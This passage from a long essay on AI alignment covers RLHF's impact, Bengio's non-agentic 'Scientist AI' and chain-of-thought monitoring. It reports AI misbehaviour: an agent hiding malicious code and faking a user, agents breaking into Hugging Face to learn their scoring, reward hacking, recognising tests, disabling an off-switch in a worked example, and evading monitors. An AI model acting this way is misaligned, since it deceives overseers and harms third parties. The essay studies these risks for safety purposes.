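where *r* is the predicted reward for an answer, *p* is the probability that the model now gives this answer, *p*₀ is the probability before reinforcement learning, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose *β* is 0.5 and a strange answer has a reward of 3, but the model has become 20 times as likely to give it. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 1.5 and the answer is worth only 1.5. An ordinary answer with a reward of 2 and an unchanged probability is still worth 2, so the training now favours it.

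The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. In tasks where the answer should have used only a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more of this training was a better investment than larger models.

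The gains in safety were less consistent. InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked for respectful answers, about the same amount without that request, and much more when asked for toxic text. During training, the contractors had put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful.

InstructGPT shows a difficulty with Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule that safety research should not raise general capability. Reinforcement learning initially lowered the model's scores on several public tests of reading and translation, and the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data. Those tests would have shown little or no gain in general capability. But the model had become much more useful to customers, and useful products attract money that pays for more capable models.

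### Christiano's defence

Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 and left at the start of 2021. His *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) defends that work mainly as a step towards harder problems. He had long expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people cannot always judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and because a system might behave well until it could seize power. He was more interested in fixes such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. But these fixes needed the same basic machinery, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to took little interest in how the method might fail, because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical anyway.

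He thought training models on human feedback had little effect on when general AI would arrive, because he believed that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, that cruder methods could fix many obvious faults, and that other developers would have adopted human feedback once it mattered commercially. He guessed that his work at OpenAI, including early work on training language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He added that losing a week in 2018 mattered little because so few people were working to reduce the risk then.

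Christiano also argued that holding back useful methods could backfire, because people would underestimate what AI could do and invest less for a while, then invest suddenly once they noticed. He preferred a gradual build-up because he expected most of the valuable safety research to happen when researchers had models that were close to dangerous. This argument assumes that people who see AI improving gradually will prepare for the risks and not just race to build it.

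In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, one reader presented Christiano with a dilemma. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they would not have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right that the dilemma leaves out timing, but if others would have developed the method anyway, that limits the benefits of his work as well as the harm.

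He also conceded that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop the method and studied other things in the meantime, since most of the follow-up research had not worked well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working on later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models about 100 times smaller than those methods turned out to need.

### ChatGPT and the money

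The critics' main example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, argued that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He said ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that it had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion. He later cited a UBS estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any earlier consumer application.

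Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and designed for conversation, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected the public to notice soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He also thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they first seemed to. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept that figure, and guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought general AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to 16 weeks, because he expected more of the new money to go directly into building general AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to training on human feedback,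 which would make that method responsible for at least four to eight weeks. The method would then have to bring the safeguard forward by more than that to shorten the time between the danger and the safeguard.

Habryka worried even more about the number of companies joining the race, since he thought regulation would be much harder with both Google and Microsoft committed to AI. Measuring the speedup in weeks leaves this out. Christiano's point about 2018 is also weaker because money that arrived after ChatGPT sped up research in 2023 and later, when many more people were working on safety and each week was more useful to them.

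### Faults under good manners

Critics also feared that human feedback would teach models to avoid behaviour that looks bad without fixing the underlying problem. Developers might then feel safe and stop looking for a deeper solution. Christiano replied that developers would have hidden the obvious faults by cruder means anyway. Researchers could still study models without this training, or deliberately train a model with a weak judge and use a stronger one to find the faults the weak judge missed.

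Training on human feedback can also create faults. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explains that people often rate text that tells them what they want to hear above true text, so training on approval encourages flattery. Raters can also be deceived or unaware of what a system is doing. Christiano's proposed experiments are a good way to study such behaviour, but they help only if developers run them and act on the results.

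### Which disagreements evidence can settle

In the InstructGPT study, contractors preferred the model trained with human feedback about 73 per cent of the time over a model of the same size that had only been trained to imitate good answers. However, the preferred model had learned from human rankings of answers as well as the written answers, so part of its advantage may have come from having more human data.

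Two OpenAI models from 2022 offer another comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning and a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement, but other readers noted that OpenAI may have changed the training data too. Habryka also blamed the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, on a lack of human feedback. His argument relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and another reader thought Microsoft had simply done the imitation training badly.

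A fairer test would give two teams the same base model and the same budget for human labour. One team would spend it on written answers and the other on comparisons between answers. Users would then choose between the two chatbots without knowing which was which. This would measure how much the method improves a product, but not how many investors it attracted.

It is harder to find out when others would have developed the method. Habryka observed that Anthropic was the only capabilities-focused company besides OpenAI that had built its own version, and many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several simpler alternatives that quickly followed, including Direct Preference Optimization, a 2023 method that trains the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. This shows that other researchers could improve the idea once it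 was public, but it is weaker evidence that they would have had the idea on their own.

### Automatic grading

Companies now combine human feedback with reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade, for example by checking a mathematical answer or running a program. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning for reasoning became central to systems such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 between 2024 and 2026. Bengio also describes training models as agents that learn to complete tasks by using software and dealing with people.

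Automatic grading removes the incentive to flatter a human rater, but a model can still exploit any difference between the test and the task. If a computer grades a program on ten test cases, a model could get full marks by writing a program that solves the problem or one that only stores the ten expected answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a model trained on its own graded attempts is limited by what the reward can identify as good, and no longer by the skill of the people it imitates.

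In that project, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on the first attempt by about two percentage points, while the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The training mostly made existing ability more reliable. This is consistent with Christiano's view that human feedback made models more useful without adding much dangerous capability, although results at a modest scale may not apply to the largest training runs.

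*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes that training on outcomes is the main reason models start trying to satisfy the grader. Working out what the grader rewards is a reliable way to score highly on almost any task, so a model might learn to do it generally. The paper cites a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3, in which the model reasoned more about its grader as training went on. It also cites a 2025 study in which models training on programming tasks wrote in their reasoning that they intended to cheat. Both findings fit the hypothesis, but neither rules out other causes, such as models becoming better at noticing how tests work.

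### Christiano's warning in 2026

On 9 November 2026, Christiano gave the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which the AI Safety Foundation (2026) listed as *AI alignment: What's working and what's not*. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he began by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people would be as powerless to stop them as one person is to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

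*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described human feedback as a temporary fix, because it rewards a model for a high score instead of teaching it to want to help. Christiano gave the example of a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, the agent hid what it had done and created a fake user to support its request. The case shows how far an agent may go to complete a task, but not which part of its training caused the behavior.

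In an interview a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said that better graders and fixes for reward hacking would help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single existing approach had more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving AI.

Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, also wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano's main reason was security. If a company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its models or methods and get ahead. He thought fixing this would take months, and admitted that few people shared his view.

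Christiano's warning is consistent with his earlier view of how human feedback could fail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016. His call to stop improving algorithms is also consistent with his estimate that the early work did little harm, because a week's acceleration does much more harm when superintelligence may be a year away than it did in 2018.

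The case for the method's benefits in his 2023 defence now looks weaker. He justified the method mainly as a step towards solutions for more capable systems, but almost ten years after the first experiments, he does not think any one of those solutions is likely to be enough. Human feedback did make models more helpful, and it gave researchers real cases of flattery and reward hacking to study. If that knowledge leads to a reliable method in time, it could still outweigh a few weeks' acceleration. Until then, the commercial benefit is much better established than the reduction in existential risk.

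Christiano himself warned against treating every improvement to human feedback as progress on alignment. He wanted each project to do more than make answers more popular. It should show that it addressed an important failure, such as a model giving users false answers when it has the information to give true ones.

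## AI that predicts instead of acting

Some researchers would rather not build general AI agents at all, even though better training might make agents safer. They favour non-agentic AI, which predicts or explains and has no goals of its own in the world. Müller doubted in 2014 that advanced AI must be an agent, and several proposals since 2012 have treated this as a choice for developers.

### Tools and services

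In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why researchers who worried about AI assumed it would act on its own conclusions. Google Maps, by contrast, calculates a good route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to follow it. A tool and an agent could make the same calculation about which action would best achieve an aim. The agent would then carry it out, whereas the tool would show a person the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives.

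The tool is safer because a person can refuse its proposals, which helps most when the person can judge them. A driver can easily see that a route goes through a lake. But a biologist who asks for the design of a new cell and gets a million letters of DNA can only trust the tool, or build the cell and see what happens.

Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute questioned whether general AI had to be a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a growing collection of AI services, each doing a limited job with limited time and resources. One might translate documents and another design circuits, while others would develop new services as people needed them. The collection could eventually do anything a general AI could, although no single service would need a long-term goal. Developers already divide up software in this way, and people could inspect what passes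 from one service to the next. But Drexler's design gives a company no reason to keep the services separate if it can earn more by joining them into one system that pursues a customer's goal from start to finish.

### Why planning far ahead is dangerous

In 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell made a more specific case against agents in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in the journal Science. They wanted governments to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which choose between plans according to how well each would serve a goal over a long period.

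The danger comes from steps that help with almost any goal. An agent cannot finish its work if someone switches it off, and it can usually do more with extra money and computers. Whether such steps are worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. For example, an agent might earn one point for every day it works, with a 1 per cent chance each day that its operators switch it off for good. It could spend the first two days disabling the switch, but would earn nothing on those days. If it plans ten days ahead, it can expect about 9.5 points by leaving the switch alone and 7.8 by disabling it. If it plans 1,000 days ahead, it can expect 99 points by leaving the switch alone and 978 by disabling it. Disabling the switch becomes the better plan once the agent plans at least 23 days ahead.

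The agent in this example has no malice or fear of death, and it could be earning its points for curing patients. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds that an agent too weak to win a conflict with people would do best to hide its aims until it was stronger.

Testing may not be a safe or reliable way to catch such an agent. According to the 2024 article, a test that gives a capable agent a real chance to escape is dangerous, but the agent may recognise an artificial test and behave well until it is over. Suppose half of all agents of some type are dangerous. Harmless agents always pass the test, and dangerous ones pass if they recognise it. If dangerous agents recognise the test 10 per cent of the time, an agent that passes has a 9 per cent chance of being dangerous. If they recognise it 90 per cent of the time, the chance is 47 per cent,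 barely lower than before the test. Apollo Research had trouble drawing conclusions from its tests of Claude 4.6, which suggests that this problem already exists.

It is harder to say which agents a ban should cover. The 23 days in the example depend on how long it takes to disable the switch. If disabling it took only half an hour, an agent planning two days ahead would already benefit from doing so. A ban limited to agents that plan months or years ahead could therefore miss some with the same incentive.

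### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, uses a broader criterion in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks people are most likely to lose control of AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He also thinks systems with only one or two of these properties can provide most of the benefits people want. Here is roughly how his criterion applies to three kinds of system.

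| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | low | low | high in its field |
| Driverless taxi | high | low | moderate |
| AI agent based on a leading language model | high | high | high |

AlphaFold does its one task far better than any person, but it does nothing until a scientist gives it a protein. A driverless taxi makes its own decisions, but only about driving. An agent based on a language model can write software, send messages and spend money with little supervision, so it is the only one of the three in Aguirre's danger zone.

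This criterion can restrict some powerful AI without restricting all of it. Its weak point is that autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add. A company can make a chatbot more autonomous by connecting it to software that acts on its answers, whereas turning AlphaFold into a general AI would require a different design and far more training. The criterion also barely addresses misuse. A narrow program that designs toxins could do enormous harm without any autonomy if malicious people used it.

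### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio's own alternative, Scientist AI, is based on a similar analysis. In their 2025 plan, he and his colleagues argue that to be dangerous, an agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals, and limit the system's actions to giving probabilities. The design has two main parts.

The first part is a world model, which proposes theories about what causes what. Each theory gets a weight that depends on how well it predicts the data and how short it is. The second part, the inference machine, uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

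The inference machine's task is harder than the world model's. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well requires a large neural network. Similarly, it is easy to estimate how likely grass is to be wet after rain, but estimating how likely it is that rain made the grass wet requires considering every other possible cause, such as snow or a sprinkler. Exact calculation is impractical for most real questions, so a neural network would learn to approximate it, partly by training on examples generated by the world model. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power.

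Scientist AI's training data would also differ from a language model's. Language models learn to continue human writing, and they may pick up the writers' flattery, lies or desire to survive. If a newspaper reports that a bridge is safe, Scientist AI would record as fact only that the newspaper made this claim. It would treat the bridge being safe as one possible explanation for the claim and a careless reporter as another. A user could then ask how likely the bridge is to be safe, instead of what a newspaper would probably print.

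### Averaging over theories

Scientist AI would base its answers on all the plausible theories it had found, not only the best one. For example, it might have two theories, A and B, about a new chemical process. B takes two more bits of information to write down. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight, so A starts with four times the weight of B. But B makes the existing data twice as likely as A does, which cuts A's lead to two to one. A therefore has a final weight of 2/3, and B has 1/3.

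According to A, the process has a 1 per cent chance of releasing a poisonous gas. According to B, the chance is 40 per cent. A system that trusted the better theory would report 1 per cent, while averaging gives

(2/3 × 1%) + (1/3 × 40%) = 14%

If the factory's limit is 5 per cent, the first system would approve the process and the second would reject it. Ordinary training can produce the first kind of mistake because it does not penalize a model for putting all its confidence in one of several explanations that fit the data.

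Averaging helps only if the world model's theories include theory B. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with nothing but an altimeter. They would start the system with all existing scientific theories. This helps more against known dangers than against ones no scientist has imagined.

### Three intended uses

The first intended use is to help scientists, for example by suggesting experiments whose results the leading theories predict differently. Suppose theory A gives a result a 10 per cent chance and theory B gives it an 80 per cent chance. If the result occurs, B's weight rises from 1/3 to 4/5. If both theories had given the result the same chance, the weights would not have changed.

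The second use is as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm under several interpretations of the safety rules and block the action if the risk was too high. The third use is to help researchers design superintelligent AI. Bengio and colleagues consider it especially dangerous to use agents for this, although companies already use agents for AI research.

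A guardrail could also check Scientist AI's own answers. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, gives an invented example in *The Case for Scientist AI*. A user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would, and a 30 per cent chance that telling the user this would lead to harm. It compares the risk of harm with the risk of not answering, and withholds the answer.

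Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, measure the risk an answer adds as a change in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of harm. They acknowledge that many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose the chance of some disaster is 0.1 per cent, and the guardrail allows any answer that raises the log-odds by less than 0.1. If 100 answers each raise it by 0.05 and the effects add up, the chance of disaster reaches about 13 per cent, although every answer passed the check. A working guardrail would also need to limit the total increase.

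### Whether training could create a hidden agent

A system that only makes predictions could still have an incentive to influence events. LawZero imagines a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the team's results. The footballer can predict a defeat and then play badly to make the prediction come true. Similarly, developers who reward a predictor for accuracy about events it can affect may teach it to make the world more predictable.

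LawZero proposes a rule called consequence invariance. Developers would score the predictor against a fixed set of data, and never on what happened after it gave its answers. Formally, swapping futures that were equally likely beforehand must not change the predictor's training score, because a change would mean that training favours some futures over others. The predictor could still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, but training would not reward it for bringing any of them about.

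A theory in the world model might also contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that the preference for short theories would give such a theory less weight. An agenda that took ten extra bits to describe would reduce the theory's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a complicated agenda would take many more bits. The argument holds if the agenda is added to a theory that is complete without it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the threat needs more research.

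Their 2026 paper puts a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

If we generated a huge number of predictors at random and grouped them by how well they do on the training objective, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share within a group. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

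The proof is short, but it leaves open whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In one of their examples, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They warn that this is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence. A single misunderstanding about what makes people vulnerable could cause all 10,000 errors together, in which case the chance could be as high as 1 per cent.

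Researchers cannot calculate *C* or *R* in practice. They could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that *R* is small. The paper covers only harm from hidden goals, not harm from deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists such agents as a subject of current research.

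### What LawZero has built

LawZero has published much more about why Scientist AI should work than about how well it works. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the program that would separate facts from claims, but does not provide the program. It also leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work.

One experiment among LawZero's publications tested ordinary language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal numbers while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some developers use one of these kinds of disturbance in training, so a model might be able to notice that it is being trained. This adds to the worry that AI systems recognise tests, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI works.

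The organisation, which started with $40 million from donors, is still small. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that it had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hoped to have 100 within a year. In the same month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale. The organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

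The immediate goal is a guardrail that other companies can attach to their models. In the 2025 plan, the first version is an existing language model with additional training, because a full Scientist AI would take longer. It might be useful, but it would start from a model that learned by imitating people, which the full design is supposed to avoid. Its success would therefore be weak evidence that the full design is safe.

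### Putting a predictor in a loop

Anyone with access to a good predictor could use it to build an agent. A simple program could query the predictor for the next step a skilled person would take toward some goal, carry out that step, include the result in the next query, and repeat. The program would supply the memory and goals that the predictor lacks. Developers have already done something similar with language models, which began as predictors of text.

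Bengio and colleagues raise this objection and propose using a second copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail that refuses dangerous requests, including those from such a program. They add that technical measures are not enough without laws and international agreements. The guardrail can protect a service that LawZero runs on its own computers, but a thief or a government with a copy of the predictor could remove the guardrail.

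In later work, they also present the loop as a benefit. Any agency the system needs would be in ordinary code that people can read, and the predictor would check each action. An auditor could then see what goal someone had given the system, which is an advantage over an agent whose goals are somewhere in billions of parameters. However, a readable goal can still be bad, and the predictor would be just as good at finding ways to achieve a bad goal as a good one.

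The spillover test is therefore a problem for Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn from much less real-world data than current systems need. If they are right, companies could use the same methods to improve their agents. LawZero's work would then hasten both the danger and the safeguard, and nobody has estimated which effect would be larger.

### Influence through answers

Even without a loop, people act on a predictor's forecasts. Suppose depositors will leave their money in a bank if the published chance of its failing is below 20 per cent, and the true chance is then 5 per cent. If the published figure is higher, they will rush to withdraw, and the true chance becomes 90 per cent. Forecasts of 5 and 90 per cent would both be accurate once published, so whichever one the predictor gives determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

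One proposed solution is to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody read its answer. There would then be only one correct forecast for the bank, and the predictor would gain nothing by manipulating its readers. But the forecast could be wrong if people did read it. The alternative in the 2026 paper is to let the predictor consider the effects of publication. If more than one forecast would be accurate, separate code would choose between them using published rules, such as a preference for the less harmful one.

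This moves the choice from the predictor to the people who write the rules. Most people would prefer the forecast that saves the bank, but the right choice is less obvious for an election forecast that affects turnout. Someone would have to decide which outcome is less harmful, and a widely used predictor would give that person considerable power. The reply is a better answer to the fear that an AI system will secretly steer the world than to the fear that its owner will.

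### Competing with agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) raised a commercial objection to tool AIs, which predict or advise but don't act. It argued that agents would outsell and outperform them. Agents would outsell tools because people are slow. If a job takes 500 steps and a person needs a minute to approve each one, approval alone takes more than eight hours. Agents would outperform tools because they can also choose which examples to study, which experiments to run, and how long to spend on a hard problem.

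Scientist AI partly answers the claim that agents perform better. Like an agent, it would choose informative experiments and spend longer on difficult questions. It would do this by calculating what would reduce its uncertainty, without being rewarded for changing the world. Nobody knows whether this would work as well as training an agent, because Bengio and colleagues have tried the underlying methods only on much smaller problems.

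The claim about sales has held up well. Agents are now the main commercial product of the leading AI companies, and customers buy them because they finish long tasks with little supervision. Bengio and colleagues hope that governments will find it easier to restrict dangerous agents if safer systems can provide many of the same benefits. That is plausible for scientific research, where an accurate prediction can be valuable in itself, but less so for a company that wants its accounts run or its software fixed.

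In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. Bengio wrote in September that agents in recent incidents had coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. This fits the theory that agents pursue whatever helps with their task, including things their developers never wanted. But the break-in is not evidence that these agents wanted to survive or had plans for the distant future. They did serious harm in pursuit of a test score, so a ban on long-term planning alone might not have prevented it. California sued OpenAI in November over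 80 incidents, including this one, in which it allegedly lost control of its AI (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*).

Incidents like this give companies a reason to buy guardrails, which are LawZero's best chance of influencing a market that prefers agents. A company can keep its agents and add a guardrail, which only has to be cheap and accurate enough. Accuracy is difficult when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and a guardrail blocks 99 per cent of dangerous actions and 2 per cent of harmless ones. It will probably stop all ten dangerous actions, but also about 200 harmless ones. A customer who sees 20 false alarms for every dangerous action stopped may switch the guardrail off.

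Bengio and colleagues say that the guardrail must also be at least as capable as the AI it watches, or the agent may find a way around it. LawZero would therefore have to match companies such as OpenAI, which was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, or persuade them to adopt its methods. Non-agentic AI does well on the test of neglect, since few people work on it, but badly on order of arrival, because capable agents are already in use and Scientist AI is not. Unless LawZero catches up quickly, favouring predictors will reduce the risk only if something also slows the development of agents, as the 2024 article proposed.

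## Reasoning that people can read

Predictors such as Scientist AI are not ready to guard the agents that companies already sell. For now, developers supervise agents partly by reading their written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The policy specialist Peter Wildeford explains in Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (2026) that this text was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

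Developers adopted written reasoning because it makes models more capable. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, calls its safety benefit accidental. Future models could instead reason at length in their internal numbers, without producing any text. This hidden reasoning (also called "latent reasoning" or "neuralese") might be faster and cheaper, but people could not read it directly. Many safety researchers therefore want developers to avoid it.

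### What passes from one step to the next

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers transforms the vector. The result at the top gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, and the program picks a word. That word goes back in at the bottom to start the next step. A model that reasons in text repeats this loop until it reaches an answer.

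In a hidden step, the model feeds the top vector itself back in at the bottom. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a text step passes on at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. The model cannot use all of that capacity, because many slightly different vectors have the same effect on what it does next.

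*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model reasoning in text keeps the internal numbers behind earlier words, but only layers above the one that produced them can use them. In a model with 60 layers, layers 41 to 60 can use a result from layer 40 when working on the next word, but layer 1 cannot. Any calculation that needs more than 60 layers in a row therefore has to pass through the text. If the same model took 100 hidden steps, it could run 6,000 layers in a row without producing a word.

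A looped model is a milder version that sends the vector through the same block of layers several times before picking each word. If it loops four times through 60 layers, it has to write a word after 240 layers of computation.

### The 2025 joint paper

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several safety organisations warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that models' reasoning might not stay readable. The paper gives two reasons why a monitor, usually another AI model, can learn something from the reasoning text. On hard tasks, a model needs the text as working memory. On easier tasks, it often writes its reasoning down anyway, and some models that cheated in tests had written things as plain as "Let's hack".

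The text shows only part of a model's reasoning, since the model can do some of it internally. Harmless-looking text is therefore weak evidence of good intentions, especially on tasks that need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's computers, would take enough planning to show up in the text. They are less sure about harms that take little planning, which become more likely as people trust AI with more high-stakes work.

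Developers could also easily lose this view of a model's reasoning. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning in plain English, and some earlier models drifted away from it. If developers also score the reasoning, for example for being short or inoffensive, it may stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions. Even training only the final answers to look good can change the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. A model with a new architecture might not need to write out its reasoning at all.

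Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create tests of how well monitors can read a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. A developer that chose an architecture with unreadable reasoning might explain the decision in its public report on the model. If the reasoning became harder to read during training, the developer might return to an earlier version.

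These requests are much weaker than a ban. Korbak and colleagues would accept slightly less readable reasoning in exchange for dramatically better alignment, and they warn that an unconditional promise to preserve today's reasoning could rule out useful safety methods.

Some of the tests now exist. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers measures that are easy to run of how readable the reasoning is and how much of the necessary thinking it covers. In April 2026, OpenAI released many of its own tests, which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

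### How much the text reveals

The best evidence for monitoring comes from programming tasks on which models could cheat. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that reading a model's reasoning can catch cheating far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. The monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it watched, o3-mini. Readable reasoning lets a weaker and more trusted model do some of the checking, although Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

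How much the text reveals depends on the difficulty of the task. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* describes tests that gave eleven models hints about the answers to questions. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, and could do so without mentioning them, but when a hint took real computation to use, they wrote the computation out.

*Monitoring Monitorability* similarly found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, and that leading models are "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a developer can get more readable reasoning by giving a smaller model longer to think, but this takes more computing power.

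Models are also getting better at working without text. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks and compared them with people. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 has a 50 per cent chance of correctly answering questions that take a person about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach 24 minutes in three years and 96 minutes in five, even without a new architecture.

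Models are also gaining control over their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models could control their reasoning as instructed in 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model. According to Forkast, by September the score had risen from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra evaded detection in some tests where OpenAI told it to. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol.

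The two findings are hard to separate because, as *Astra is hard to monitor* points out, some of OpenAI's evidence that Astra is aligned comes from monitoring. Suppose each model misbehaves 100 times, and the monitor catches 80 cases with the old model but only 40 with the new one. The number of flags halves although behaviour has not improved. Monitors can see a model's actions as well as its reasoning, so missed cases probably do not explain the whole improvement, but the flags alone are not enough to tell how much of it is real.

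Readable text could make supervision worse if a monitor relies on it too much. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. The usual response is to treat the text as one of several sources of evidence. Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring only as an addition to other safety research, and OpenAI now wants to combine it with monitors that analyze a model's internal numbers, which draws on interpretability research.

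### Leaving the reasoning out of the score
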